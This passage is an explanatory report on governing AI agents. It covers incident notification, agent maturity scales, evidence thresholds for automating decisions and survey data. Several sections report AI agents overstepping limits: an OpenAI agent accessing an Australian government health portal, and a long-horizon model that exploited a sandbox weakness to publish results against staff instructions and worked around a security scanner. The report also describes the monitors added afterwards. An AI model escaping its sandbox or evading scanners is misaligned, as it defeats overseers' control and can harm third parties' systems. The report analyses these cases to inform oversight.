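The two companies were already in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking as a possible victim. The link emerged three days later, when they compared their findings and the details matched. OpenAI gave notice the same day. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. A week after its first statement, it disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services, and said it would keep notifying the owners directly.

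Notice took much longer in Australia. Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, runs a portal for Medicare statistics. Documents tabled in parliament show how the notice passed from OpenAI to the prime minister's office, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out these documents in order.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since access |
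|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the problem, informs the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline | 88 |
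| 17 September | The responsible minister's advisers receive a briefing | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September. As Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports, he criticised OpenAI's delay in notifying the government and said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the access. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

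The prime minister's office learned of the incident after 92 days. The first 54 passed before OpenAI is known to have documented it, the next 29 before OpenAI sent its email, and the last 9 within the Australian government. Faster escalation inside the government could have saved nine days at most. The 29 days are harder to judge. OpenAI found this incident during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, whereas Hugging Face had already announced an intrusion when OpenAI found the link to it. The tabled documents do not show what OpenAI did during those 29 days.

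The email went to an address for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The contract could require the retailer to notify the manufacturer within 24 hours of documenting any trouble the retailer's agent causes there, and to phone a named person if nobody acknowledges the message within an hour. An organisation with no contract, such as Services Australia in this case, depends on how often its staff check the public address.

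Services Australia also rated the incident "low" in impact, and its security chief planned to brief the minister's office at a regular catch-up. The rating may have been reasonable for the technical damage, but it did not reflect how much the government would care that another organisation's AI agent was responsible. The retailer could report every incident caused by another organisation's agent straight to its chief operating officer, whatever the damage.

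By 18 September, staff in the minister's office were worried that OpenAI might publish first. The agency's security chief said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to disclose anything about the breach without mutual consent. Nobody had the authority to decide on disclosure for both organisations, and no contract between them covered it. The retailer and the manufacturer could agree now on who announces an incident and how much warning the other receives.

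## What the stages of governance maturity contain

The manufacturer may ask how well the retailer governs its agents before letting them claim credits. "We are at level 3" would be a poor answer, because published scales define level 3 differently. On one scale, a person approves every action an agent takes. On another, a person receives the conflicts that software cannot settle. On a third, software enforces the rules while the agent runs.

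### Three things that people call maturity

An agent's autonomy level is how much it may do without approval, and an organisation's maturity level is how developed its governance is. Sempf also treats a growing stock of precedents as a sign that governance is maturing. An organisation can be high on one of these measures and low on another, as three hypothetical organisations illustrate.

| | Agent's autonomy | Organisation's governance | Precedents |
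|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agency | High: books and cancels trips without approval | Low: nobody has written down what the agent may do | None |
| Hospital pharmacy | Low: drafts prescriptions for a pharmacist to sign | High: every agent has an owner, and staff rehearse shutting agents down | 12 |
| Parcel company | Medium: reroutes parcels but asks before paying compensation | Low: nobody has reviewed a precedent since writing it | 600 |

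The travel agency has the most autonomous agent and probably the most to worry about. The parcel company has 600 precedents, but it is impossible to tell from the number alone whether they reflect long experience or many outdated rules.

*AgentStripes* (2026), a proposal for grading individual agents, also separates models of organisational readiness from scales of capability and autonomy. A company that confuses the two may try to "mature" by giving its agents more freedom when it should be improving its controls.

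### How much one agent may do

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, published a four-level scale, which IT-Online reported in May 2026. The examples in the table are for the refund agent.

| Level | What the agent may do | Example | Governance that Gartner recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | Read certain data and show results to the user who asked | Summarise a customer's orders | Limited data access, usage logs, basic tests |
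| 2. Advise | Recommend or draft, while a person carries out the action | Draft a refund for a clerk to enter | Also accuracy tests, and training in when to rely on the agent |
| 3. Act with approval | Act once a person has approved that action | Pay a refund after a clerk approves it | Security tests, approval records, a plan for incidents |
| 4. Act autonomously | Act within limits, while people review exceptions, logs and overall results | Pay ordinary refunds alone | Continuous monitoring, quick reversal, automatic stops, a clear owner |

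The retailer's refund agent is at Level 4 because people see only its exceptions. The £4,800 refund that went to the chief operating officer for a decision was one of those exceptions, so it doesn't change the agent's level.

Gartner advises organisations to match the controls to the level, since a higher level on this scale is not a better one. Strict controls on a simple agent slow the work and tempt employees to build agents outside official channels, while light controls on an autonomous agent leave the company exposed. An organisation can also move an agent down the scale. Gartner predicts that 40% of enterprises will demote or retire autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps they discover only after an incident.

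*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines five levels, A1 to A5, for what an organisation authorises an agent to do, regardless of what the agent is capable of. The organisation chooses the level according to how much accountability it will accept. At A3, the agent carries out multi-step tasks, and people handle exceptions and escalations without overseeing each step. This is closer to Gartner's Level 4 than to its Level 3, where a person approves every action. A supplier and a customer who both specify "level 3" in a contract could therefore have very different agents in mind.

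### The pattern inherited from software engineering

Most maturity scales for organisations descend from the Capability Maturity Model. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the late 1980s and early 1990s because the US Department of Defense wanted a way to judge whether contractors could deliver software reliably. The model has five levels, and the last column of the table applies them to the retailer's escalations.

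| Level | Meaning | The retailer's escalations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Results depend on individuals | The chief operating officer happens to see the alert and asks a good question |
| 2. Repeatable | A team can repeat an earlier success | The payments team handles the next flagged refund in the same way |
| 3. Defined | The whole organisation follows one documented process | Every domain uses the same record, chain of adjudicators and fallback |
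| 4. Managed | The organisation measures the process and its results | The retailer tracks waiting times and how many planted errors reviewers catch |
| 5. Optimizing | The organisation uses the measurements to improve the process | Long waits in one queue lead the retailer to give a second person authority over those cases |

A level in this model is a grade for how an organisation works. A Level 1 company can write an excellent program if it has talented programmers, but it cannot count on doing so again. Each level above the first has a list of process areas, such as project planning or peer review. An organisation reaches a level only when it meets the goals for every area listed for that level and the levels below it.

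*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) also uses a five-level scale, but describes its levels as categories for analysis, not as stages of maturity. At Level 3 of its human oversight scale, people review AI outputs at defined points before anyone acts on them. Every organisation interviewed used Level 3 by default, and national defence law required one of them to do so. That organisation would break the law if it moved to a level with less review, so staying at Level 3 is not a sign of immaturity.

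### Levels for coordinating agents and for running a fleet

AWS's *Multi-agent orchestration* keeps the older model's five levels and much of its naming. At Level 1, agents coordinate directly, and their conflicts produce deadlocks or inconsistent data. Level 2 adds a central arbiter for critical conflicts. At Level 3, the company stores its arbitration policies separately from the arbiter's code, and the arbiter notifies a person of any conflict it cannot resolve. At Level 4, the arbiter becomes active only when a conflict occurs, and engineers cause faults on a schedule to test whether substitute agents take over. At Level 5, the company continuously recalibrates its policies using operating data.

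Escalation to a person appears only at Level 3. The two levels above it improve the systems around the arbiter but don't cover how people decide the cases they receive. The descriptions also name Amazon's products, so a company on another platform has to work out the equivalents. AWS gives no rule for placing a company that matches Level 4 on substitute agents and Level 2 on arbitration.

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) avoids ambiguity by using numerical thresholds to define four levels of maturity for hospitals. An ad hoc hospital has isolated agents, a managed one has shared access controls and logs, an integrated one has agents that work from shared information, and an optimised one has a central program that sets priorities and resolves conflicts. A hospital reaches a level only if it meets all seven thresholds for that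 level.

| Measure | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a named owner | At least 80% | At least 95% | At least 99% |
| Median time to revoke an agent's credentials | 14 days or less | 7 days or less | 48 hours or less |
| Agents' uses of tools that the system logs | At least 60% | At least 85% | At least 95% |
| Agents running without an active owner or approval | At most 10% | At most 5% | At most 2% |
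| Workflows limited to the patient data they need | At least 60% | At least 80% | At least 95% |
| Agents operating outside their approved configuration | At most 15% | At most 8% | At most 3% |
| Incidents per agent per month | At most 0.10 | At most 0.05 | At most 0.02 |

The figures come mostly from expert opinion, regulators' expectations and assumptions. They also give odd results in small fleets, where a single agent can shift the percentage a lot. If a community hospital has four agents and one loses its owner, only 75% have owners and the hospital cannot be at Level 2. An academic centre with 22 agents, one of them without an owner, still has owners for 95.5%, which is enough for Level 3.

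None of the seven measures concerns escalation. Prakash and colleagues have a rule for conflicts: an agent that plans discharges cannot override one that checks medication while a clinical risk is unresolved. But a hospital could meet every Level 4 threshold even if it took three days for a doctor to review such conflicts. Naming an owner for each agent does not solve this, because the two agents may have different owners with no authority over each other.

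### Levels of verified authority

*The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) uses a six-level scale to grade how well an organisation knows who may decide what. The scale starts from the observation that the decision rights set out in documents often differ from those followed in practice.

| Level | What the organisation has done |
|---|---|
| L0. Undocumented | People know from habit who decides, and nobody has written it down |
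| L1. Documented | A chart or policy names the decision-maker, but nobody has compared it with practice |
| L2. Object resolved | Staff have checked that policies, procedures and software all refer to the same thing, such as the same customer account |
| L3. DNA measured | For at least one high-stakes decision, the organisation has measured how far practice departs from the documents |
| L4. Tri-functionally affirmed | Business, technical and governance staff must each confirm a measurement before anyone uses it |
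| L5. Agent-design audited | Independent reviewers also check who sets the agents' goals, their permissions and the data on which their authority depends |

Shariff calls an organisation's pattern of who really decides its "DNA". The simplest way to measure it is to compare, for a sample of past decisions, the person named in the policy with the person who made the decision. Suppose the retailer's policy reserves exceptions to the fraud rule for the head of fraud. If the records show that on-call analysts made 20 of last year's 50 exceptions, the divergence is 40%, and the real authority sits below the documented role. The remedy depends on the direction of the divergence. In this case, the retailer may want to stop the analysts, or it may decide that they handle such cases well and give them the authority in writing.

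The three confirmations at L4 guard against different errors, two of which one team working alone could easily miss. Someone from the business confirms that the policy is current, since the retailer might have authorised the analysts in a memo last spring. An engineer confirms that the records are complete and correctly dated. Someone from compliance, audit or risk confirms that the planned use of the result is proportionate.

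At L5, the organisation applies the same scrutiny to the people who configure its agents. Shariff argues that an agent has no ambition of its own and is therefore a perfect instrument for whoever controls its goals and permissions. He recommends oversight from outside the technology department, such as an internal audit team or a committee of the board. He stresses that the model has no empirical validation yet.

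### CASE and its exit criteria

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) argue that governing agents consists of four separate problems. The four layers of their framework cover, in order, the single agent, the interactions between agents, the people who supervise them, and the daily running of the whole fleet. Their maturity model has five levels, each with a criterion for leaving it.

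| Level | Main features | Criterion for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| L0. Ad hoc | Limits written into prompts, informal review | One agent in production whose monitoring has passed an audit and feeds back into its behaviour |
| L1. Controlled | Monitoring and defined ways to intervene for each agent | A map of every path on which agents interact, with monitoring |
| L2. Emergence-aware | Automatic stops that keep one agent's error from spreading to others | Proof of sufficient oversight capacity for every team of people and agents |
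| L3. Requisite | Supervision in tiers, with measured capacity and terms for handing over cases | Agents' autonomy across the fleet rises and falls with their record of errors |
| L4. Autonomic | People set the limits and no longer supervise individual agents | None, but the organisation renews its certification whenever the system changes |

The criterion for leaving L2 comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisations. Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs at least as many kinds of response as there are kinds of disturbance. Telukunta and colleagues write the condition as

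$$V_{\text{human}} \times G \ge V_{\text{agents}}$$

where $V_{\text{agents}}$ is the variety of the agents' behaviour, $V_{\text{human}}$ is the variety people can handle unaided, and $G$ is the gain from tools such as automatic sorting and summaries. The condition has to hold at the busiest time, not on average.

Variety is hard to measure, as Telukunta and colleagues admit, so the retailer might count cases instead. Its four reviewers can together decide 120 a day. If a sale produces 180 a day, $G$ must be at least 1.5, so tools have to raise each reviewer's output by half. Counting cases is an imperfect substitute because one decision might settle 180 cases of the same kind, while 180 different conflicts would each need thought. The condition also treats a tool that speeds up approvals as a gain, whether or not reviewers still notice errors. CASE partly compensates for this by separately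 requiring organisations to measure the quality of their approvals.

An organisation's official level comes from a score. Assessors give each layer a mark $m$ between 0 and 1, and the overall score is

$$M = 0.6\, m_{\min} + 0.4\, \bar{m},$$

where $m_{\min}$ is the lowest mark and $\bar{m}$ the average. L1 begins at 0.25, L2 at 0.50, L3 at 0.75 and L4 at 1.00, so the top level needs a perfect mark in every layer.

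In an example by Telukunta and colleagues, a company has marks of 0.75 for single agents, 0.25 for interactions, 0.50 for supervision and 0.75 for operations. These average about 0.56, but the company's overall score is only 0.375, which is L1. Raising the mark for single agents by 0.25 would lift the score to 0.40, still L1, while raising the mark for interactions by the same amount would lift it to 0.55, which is L2. The formula is designed to encourage spending on the weakest layer because the layers depend on each other. A company that gets better at launching agents creates more interactions and more cases for people to supervise.

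The score and the exit criteria can give different levels. Suppose a company has an agent that meets the criterion for leaving L0, and marks of 0.50 for single agents, supervision and operations, but has done nothing about interactions. Its score is 0.4 × 0.375, or 0.15, which puts it at L0. A company with one layer missing can score at most 0.30, even with perfect marks in the other three. Anyone who quotes a CASE level should therefore give the four marks as well.

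### What the models require of escalation

The table compares the level descriptions and scoring criteria of the four organisational models. The last column lists which of five things each model leaves out: who adjudicates, what the case record contains, deadlines for decisions, the load on reviewers, and the review of precedents.

| Model | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels | Not mentioned |
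|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 1–2: agents or an arbiter settle conflicts, with no escalation to people | 3: a person receives conflicts the arbiter cannot settle | 4–5: the company tests the machinery and keeps adjusting arbitration policies | Who the person is, the case record, deadlines, reviewer load, precedents |
| Healthcare (Prakash and colleagues) | 1: no requirement | 2–3: most agents have named owners, and the system logs most uses of tools | 4: a central program resolves conflicts | Adjudicators, the case record, deadlines, reviewer load, precedents |
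| Authority (Shariff) | L0–L1: documents come to name who decides | L2–L3: the organisation checks at least one important decision right against practice | L4–L5: three functions confirm the result, and independent reviewers audit agent design | The case record, deadlines, reviewer load, precedents |
| CASE (Telukunta and colleagues) | L0–L1: informal review, then defined ways to intervene | L2: must prove oversight capacity before moving up | L3–L4: case summaries with a proposed remedy, time limits for handovers, override rights tied to roles, measured capacity | Precedents |

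CASE is the only one of the four to cover deadlines and reviewer load. Under CASE, the most serious alerts also skip every tier and go to an accountable executive, so that nobody in between can soften bad news.

No model in the table assesses whether an organisation reviews its precedents. Level 5 of the AWS model comes closest, but it covers adjusting a policy from operating data, which is different from asking whether the reason for a past decision still holds. An organisation could reach the top of all four scales with hundreds of outdated precedents in force. The retailer would have to check for itself that people review its precedents by the dates set in them.

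### What a level should measure

Telukunta and colleagues criticise earlier models for measuring whether governance activities exist and how widely an organisation has adopted them. Their main example is Acharya's (2026) model, which has five levels across twelve areas of governance and draws on two general standards for managing AI risk. They call CASE a "scientific" alternative because it matches each layer to an established discipline, such as control theory for single agents.

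The contrast is smaller than they suggest, because marks of 0.25 and 0.50 also measure existence and adoption. Assessors give a layer one of these marks by counting how many mechanisms from a list the company has deployed, and how widely. For supervision, the list has nine entries, and a company with three of them on some of its agents earns 0.25. The list is more specific, however, and the assessors accept only documentary evidence. Regular drills become compulsory at 0.75, and only a mark of 1.00 requires the company to measure whether its mechanisms work.

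*CAGE-1* (2026), a method for evaluating companies' agents, grades technical enforcement. At Level 0, a behaviour is uncontrolled. At Level 1, control depends on human review or another manual process. At Level 2, the company has documented the control. At Level 3, software enforces it at runtime, and at Level 4, the company can also monitor it, prove it and replay what happened. An agent should reach Level 3 or 4 on high-risk matters before it goes into production. An agent that can initiate refunds needs stronger evidence than one that summarises public help pages.

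Human review ranks second from the bottom on this scale. That ranking makes sense for the steps that bring a case to the chief operating officer, but not for her decision. If the refund stops only because a clerk notices the fraud flag, the control is at Level 1. If the governance layer stops the payment every time, it is at Level 3. The retailer escalated the case so that a person would choose between the two rules, so it should grade the suspension, the routing and the final check before payment, and leave her choice off this scale.

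Software can also enforce an approval rule perfectly while giving the decision to the wrong person. Suppose a configuration file lists the customer service manager as an approver for fraud exceptions, although the manager has no authority over the fraud rule. The software will enforce that list without fail, which satisfies Level 3 of *CAGE-1*, and only a check like Shariff's would reveal the mistake. A company may also know exactly who holds authority but have no software to stop an agent that ignores it. For escalation, a company has to verify authority before enforcing it, because software that enforces the wrong name will repeat the error in every case.

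### What people do at the top level

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages of autonomy. People first make the decisions with an agent's advice, then share the work with it, then let it act within narrow limits and review what it does, and finally leave it to act under policies and audits. Their direct participation falls as the agent proves reliable, but records, accountability and the power to intervene remain throughout. *Separating Capability from Permission* goes further in its top two levels, A4 and A5, which it informally labels "mind on" and "mind off". Control moves from supervision to rules set beforehand and finally to delegated authority.

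CASE describes a similar move for organisations, but its top level may need more people than it appears to. Autonomy there depends on an error budget, the number of bad decisions a company will tolerate in a period. If the retailer wants 99.5% of its agents' 300,000 monthly decisions to be sound, the budget is

$$B = (1 - 0.995) \times 300{,}000 = 1{,}500.$$

As the agents use up the budget, the company narrows what they may do alone and sends more decisions to people. If that raised the retailer's escalation rate from 1% to 2%, its reviewers would receive 200 cases a day but could decide only 120. The extra work would come when the agents were performing badly, and it would fall to people who had spent months setting limits instead of deciding cases. A company at this level needs reserve reviewers who regularly practise deciding cases.

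The top level of the AWS model replaces periodic reviews of arbitration policies with continuous adjustment, and does not specify whether a person approves each change. By contrast, the top level of Shariff's Authority model adds people to audit whoever controls the agents' permissions. If the retailer let software change overnight which domain has priority over flagged accounts, that could count as Level 5 on the AWS scale. It would not meet L5 on Shariff's scale unless independent reviewers had checked who controls the software and what it may change.

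Much of this disagreement disappears once the type of work is specified. The autonomy scales and CASE have people approve fewer individual actions at their top levels, while the top levels of the AWS and Authority models do not cover such approvals. People still matter in setting the limits, auditing those who set them and deciding conflicts that no rule covers. A company that treats fewer approvals as progress should check that somebody is doing those three jobs.

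### The retailer on two scales

The retailer stores its rules separately from its engine, saves the state of a suspended refund and sends unresolved conflicts to people. If it also keeps a register of its agents and documents a substitute for each critical one, it would be at Level 3 on the AWS scale. It would not be at Level 4, because nobody runs scheduled tests to see whether the substitutes take over.

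On Shariff's scale, the same company is at L1. Its escalation record lists the head of fraud, the chief operating officer and the chief executive in order, so the authority is in writing. But nobody has compared the list with who really grants exceptions, or checked that "customer" means the same thing in both domains. If the payments system identifies a customer by card and the fraud system by login, a couple who share a card are one customer to the payments system and two to the fraud system. An exception for one of them might then release a payment to the other.

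The retailer can be at both Level 3 and L1 without either assessor being wrong, because the AWS level rises when engineers build something and Shariff's rises when somebody verifies who may decide. The retailer's engineers could schedule the missing tests next month and have a good claim to Level 4, while the alerts kept going to a list that nobody had checked. Two assessors might also disagree on a single scale, and *AgentStripes* found that none of the maturity models for agents it examined includes data on how often assessors agree on a level.

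The engineers' work does make the other task easier, because the governance layer already records who decided each escalated case. An auditor could compare those names with the written policy in a few days. But the result would cover only that decision, so the retailer might reach L3 for exceptions to the fraud rule and still be at L0 for refunds as vouchers, where nobody has written down who decides.

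## Moving between stages, and the evidence that it helps

Suppose the retailer's chief operating officer has turned her decision on the £4,800 refund into a precedent. Before the software applies that precedent without human approval, somebody has to judge whether the software will decide such cases well enough. A trial period can provide the evidence. Human adjudicators still decide every refund to a flagged account, while the software records what it would have done. The adjudicators see its answer only after they have decided, to avoid automation bias.

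When the software and the adjudicator disagree, the adjudicator may be wrong, so someone else has to review the case. The case counts as a failure if the reviewer finds that the software's answer was wrong.

### How many clean cases are enough

Let $p$ be the software's true failure rate. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which so clean a record would occur only 5% of the time:

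$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred clean cases show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases. If one case fails, the retailer needs about 4,700 cases in total, and if two fail, it needs about 6,300.

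These figures assume that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only 70%, the retailer needs about 4,300 apparently clean cases instead of 3,000. The cases also have to be independent. Three thousand refunds from one weekend sale of one camera would test the software on much the same case. And the count has to include every failure. A team that restarts from zero after each one will eventually get 3,000 clean cases in a row, even if the software never improves.

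Many promotions do not need a rate as low as 0.1%. A cautious retailer would put the upper bound in place of $p$ in the cost rule for escalation, and let the software decide alone once

$$\frac{3}{n} \le q + \frac{c}{L}.$$

In the next table, as before, the adjudicator's error rate $q$ is 1%, the cost of a review $c$ is £20 and the loss from a mistake $L$ is the amount of the refund. The conflict occurs eight times a month.

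| Promotion | Upper bound required | Clean cases | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds up to £500 | 5% | 60 | 7.5 months |
| Refunds up to £1,000 | 3% | 100 | 12.5 months |
| Refunds up to £4,800 | 1.4% | 212 | 26.5 months |
| Any refund, if the retailer insists on 0.1% | 0.1% | 3,000 | 31 years |

The retailer could therefore start with small refunds and raise the limit in steps. Each step still needs some large cases in the record, because thieves have more reason to attempt a £4,800 refund than a £40 one. Once they learn that nobody reviews refunds below £500, they may also start asking for £490.

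### Rare conflicts and new models

Some conflicts are rare and severe. During a suspected attack, for example, the fraud domain may try to freeze every payout while the payments domain has a duty to pay hundreds of suppliers. If this happens twice a year, collecting 3,000 cases would take 1,500 years, and even the 300 needed to show a rate below 1% would take 150 years. Other retailers' records would add cases, but those companies have different rules and software. A simulation can generate thousands of attacks, but only variations on what its designers imagined.

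A clean record can't justify automation here, so the retailer should leave the decision to a person. It can also limit the harm from a mistake such as a false alarm, for example by authorising an agent to freeze payouts for only one hour while people decide.

With frequent conflicts, the problem is instead that the software changes. A record applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and rules that produced it. If the retailer replaces its language model every four months, a conflict that occurs eight times a month yields 32 cases per model, enough to show only that the failure rate is below about 9%. The retailer gets 3,000 ordinary refunds within a day, but checking them at 12 minutes each would take one reviewer 100 working days.

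Part of the old record stays useful because the engine that applies a precedent is separate from the model. A new model doesn't change how the engine compares an amount with a limit, but it may change how the agent describes the action to the engine. The retailer can test this by running saved cases through the new model and comparing its descriptions with the old ones. The test would miss any behaviour that the saved cases don't trigger.

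### How OpenAI withdrew and restored a model's access

OpenAI suspended its own staff's access to a model because of unexpected behaviour of this kind, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and given it to a limited group under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which a model runs. The new model often kept trying to get past those limits, which OpenAI's existing tests had not detected.

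In one incident, staff had asked the model to work on a public benchmark and post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's own instructions called for a submission to a public site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then publishing the results. In another incident, it worked around a security scanner while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was not enough, since a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody would approve.

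OpenAI paused access and made several changes before restoring it:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a session and can pause it and alert the user.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. Limited access resumed, and several weeks later OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

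The order of these steps is sensible, and the monitoring continued after access returned. The evidence for restoring access is harder to assess, because OpenAI gives neither the number of replays nor the share of unwanted actions caught. Even after thirty replays without a serious miss, the true rate of serious misses could plausibly be as high as about 10%. The replayed situations also came from the failures that had guided the repairs, and OpenAI notes that a replay doesn't always prompt the same unwanted action.

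The weeks of real use are better evidence because nobody selected those tasks to match the safeguards, but this evidence depends on what OpenAI could detect. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the same day it found evidence linking its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face a week earlier.

When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether it was a false alarm. This is quick, but the user also wants the task finished. The retailer's equivalent would be letting the head of payments overrule a stop on payments.

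### Approving a promotion and reversing it

OpenAI does not name who approved the model's return or state what result would have been good enough. An organisation should decide both before a trial begins, or the people running the trial may accept whatever result they get. Cheng and colleagues want agents to advance on demonstrated reliability and safety, "rather than assumptions of readiness". Applying that principle still requires a numerical threshold and a named person to approve each advance.

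At the retailer, the head of payments can propose the promotion but has an interest in faster refunds, and the head of fraud will answer for the losses, so both should have to agree. An internal auditor should confirm that the count includes every failure. The chief operating officer wrote the precedent, so she should not be the only judge of how well it works. The approval should cover one kind of conflict, up to a stated amount, for one version of the software, and should lapse after a fixed time unless somebody renews it.

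Reversing a promotion should be easier than granting one. The automatic stops that Gartner (2026) recommends for autonomous agents can safely work without anyone's approval, because they only reduce the agents' authority. The retailer might use these triggers:

| Event | Immediate response | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|
| A failure that costs more than £1,000 | People decide all cases of that kind | A repair, a new trial and approval by both domain owners |
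| Two smaller failures within 100 cases | The limit drops by one step | A new run of clean cases at the lower limit |
| A new model, tool or rule | The software returns to the trial stage | A replay of old cases, then enough fresh ones |
| A fault in the audit log or the monitoring | People decide until somebody repairs it | Confirmation that the records are complete |

The trigger is two failures because a single failure may be bad luck. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, there is about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 100 cases, so demoting the software after every small mistake would fairly often demote a good system. The chance of two or more failures is only 0.5%. After a costly failure, the retailer should not wait for a second one, because a needless return to human review causes some delay and costs £20 a case, while an undetected fault could cost thousands. The retailer also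 needs enough reviewers for the returned cases, and if they are overloaded, that is a reason to lower the agents' volume as well.

### Written rules that give out as agents gain authority

A promotion can also take an AI system beyond what an organisation's rules cover. Poudyal (2026), in *Stress-testing university AI governance*, tested this with 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia. He wrote 15 scenarios in five groups, such as assessment, research, and an AI system representing a student. Within each group, the activity stayed much the same while the system acted more and more independently.

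For each university and scenario, Poudyal checked whether the documents led to an accountable decision. The documents had to cover the situation, give somebody the authority to decide, provide a usable procedure and protect the people affected. A strong result on one of these requirements could not make up for missing another. The examples in the table come from the scenarios on assessment.

| The system's role | Example | Cases with a complete route to a decision |
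|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Helps a student draft an assignment | 16 of 25 |
| Delegation | Produces the assignment for the student | 4 of 25 |
| Autonomous substitution | Completes a semester's assignments alone | 0 of 25 |

All four delegation cases with a complete route concerned assessment, where universities already had rules about who did the work. The documents never directly contradicted each other. In 50 of the 75 cases, they named a role in general terms but did not give its holder adequate criteria or a process for deciding. In 30 of those 50, this was the only serious gap.

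Poudyal did all the coding himself and saw only public documents, so some universities may have internal procedures that fill the gaps. His coding rules also count silence as a failure, although a sensible dean might handle an unusual case well without written criteria. He presents the fully autonomous scenarios as stress tests, not forecasts. The pattern is still informative because the same documents that worked for a drafting tool stopped working for a more independent system. A university can therefore become less well governed if it lets its systems do more without changing its rules.

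The retailer can run the same test before each promotion. "The head of fraud decides exceptions" only names a role. A complete entry would also give the grounds for an exception, the way to request one and the person who hears an objection. In 14 of the 16 successful augmentation cases, the documents gave somebody the authority, criteria and procedure to reach an answer, with a route for review, rather than dictating the answer.

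### Where organisations say they stand

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. Its report, *State of AI trust in 2026*, scores them on strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and the control of AI agents, using a four-level maturity model. The average score was 2.3. Only about 30% of organisations reached level 3 or higher in strategy, governance or the control of agents.

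The average a year earlier was 2.0, but the two figures are not strictly comparable. The earlier survey, McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, drew on more than 750 leaders in 38 countries and scored four areas, without a separate one for agents. Control of agents is one of the weaker areas, so adding it may have lowered the new average, and the real improvement could be larger than 0.3. Some of the measured increase could equally have come from a change in who answered.

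Respondents worked on AI governance, risk or investment at the organisations they answered for, so many were in effect assessing their own work. Organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI averaged 2.6, against 1.8 for those without one. McKinsey takes this as a sign that ownership matters, and it probably does. But governance is one of the five areas in the score, so naming an owner may raise the score even if nothing else improves.

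The share of organisations reporting an AI incident stayed at about 8% while average maturity rose. This doesn't show whether maturity helps, because companies also used more AI, and better monitoring finds more incidents. In the earlier survey, 22% of companies that had invested in responsible AI reported fewer incidents as a result, but this was their own impression, and there was no comparison group.

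A smaller survey by the software company R Systems and the research firm Everest Group found that 7% of 206 organisations had policies specifically for agents, according to TechTarget's *Agentic governance must go beyond traditional IT practice*. R Systems develops AI systems for other companies, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

Gartner forecasts that 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027, but its announcement gives no data or method. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the firm's earlier survey of 360 IT application leaders, conducted in May and June 2025 (Gartner, 2025). Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, although 75% were piloting or using agents of some kind. Since enterprises can only demote or decommission agents they already have, the forecast can come true only if autonomous agents have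 spread very quickly since 2025 or Gartner is counting many agents that are less than fully autonomous.

### What maturity did for software quality

The best evidence that a higher maturity level improves results comes from software engineering. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) studied 30 products from one large IT firm. Those developed at higher levels of the Capability Maturity Model had better quality. The more disciplined process took extra work, but fewer defects and less rework saved more time and effort than it added.

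A later study looked at how serious the defects were. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, analysed 7,545 defects in a large inventory system that one firm built over twenty years, as it rose from level 1 to level 5. At higher levels, a smaller share of the defects were severe. The size of the benefit during development depended on the project:

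| Type of project | Severe share of development defects at level 1 | At level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex software | 66% | 45% |
| Simple software | 61% | 60% |
| Clear requirements | 64% | 47% |
| Ambiguous requirements | Little difference between the levels | |

Outsiders made all the appraisals, which removes the main weakness of McKinsey's scores. Following one firm also avoids comparing rich companies with poor ones. But the firm's level mostly rose with time, so anything else that improved over those twenty years could account for part of the gain. Harter and colleagues checked the experience, turnover and size of the firm's teams and found no significant effect. The firm slipped from level 3 to level 2 in the thirteenth year and recovered in the next. The share of severe defects tended to be higher when the level was lower.

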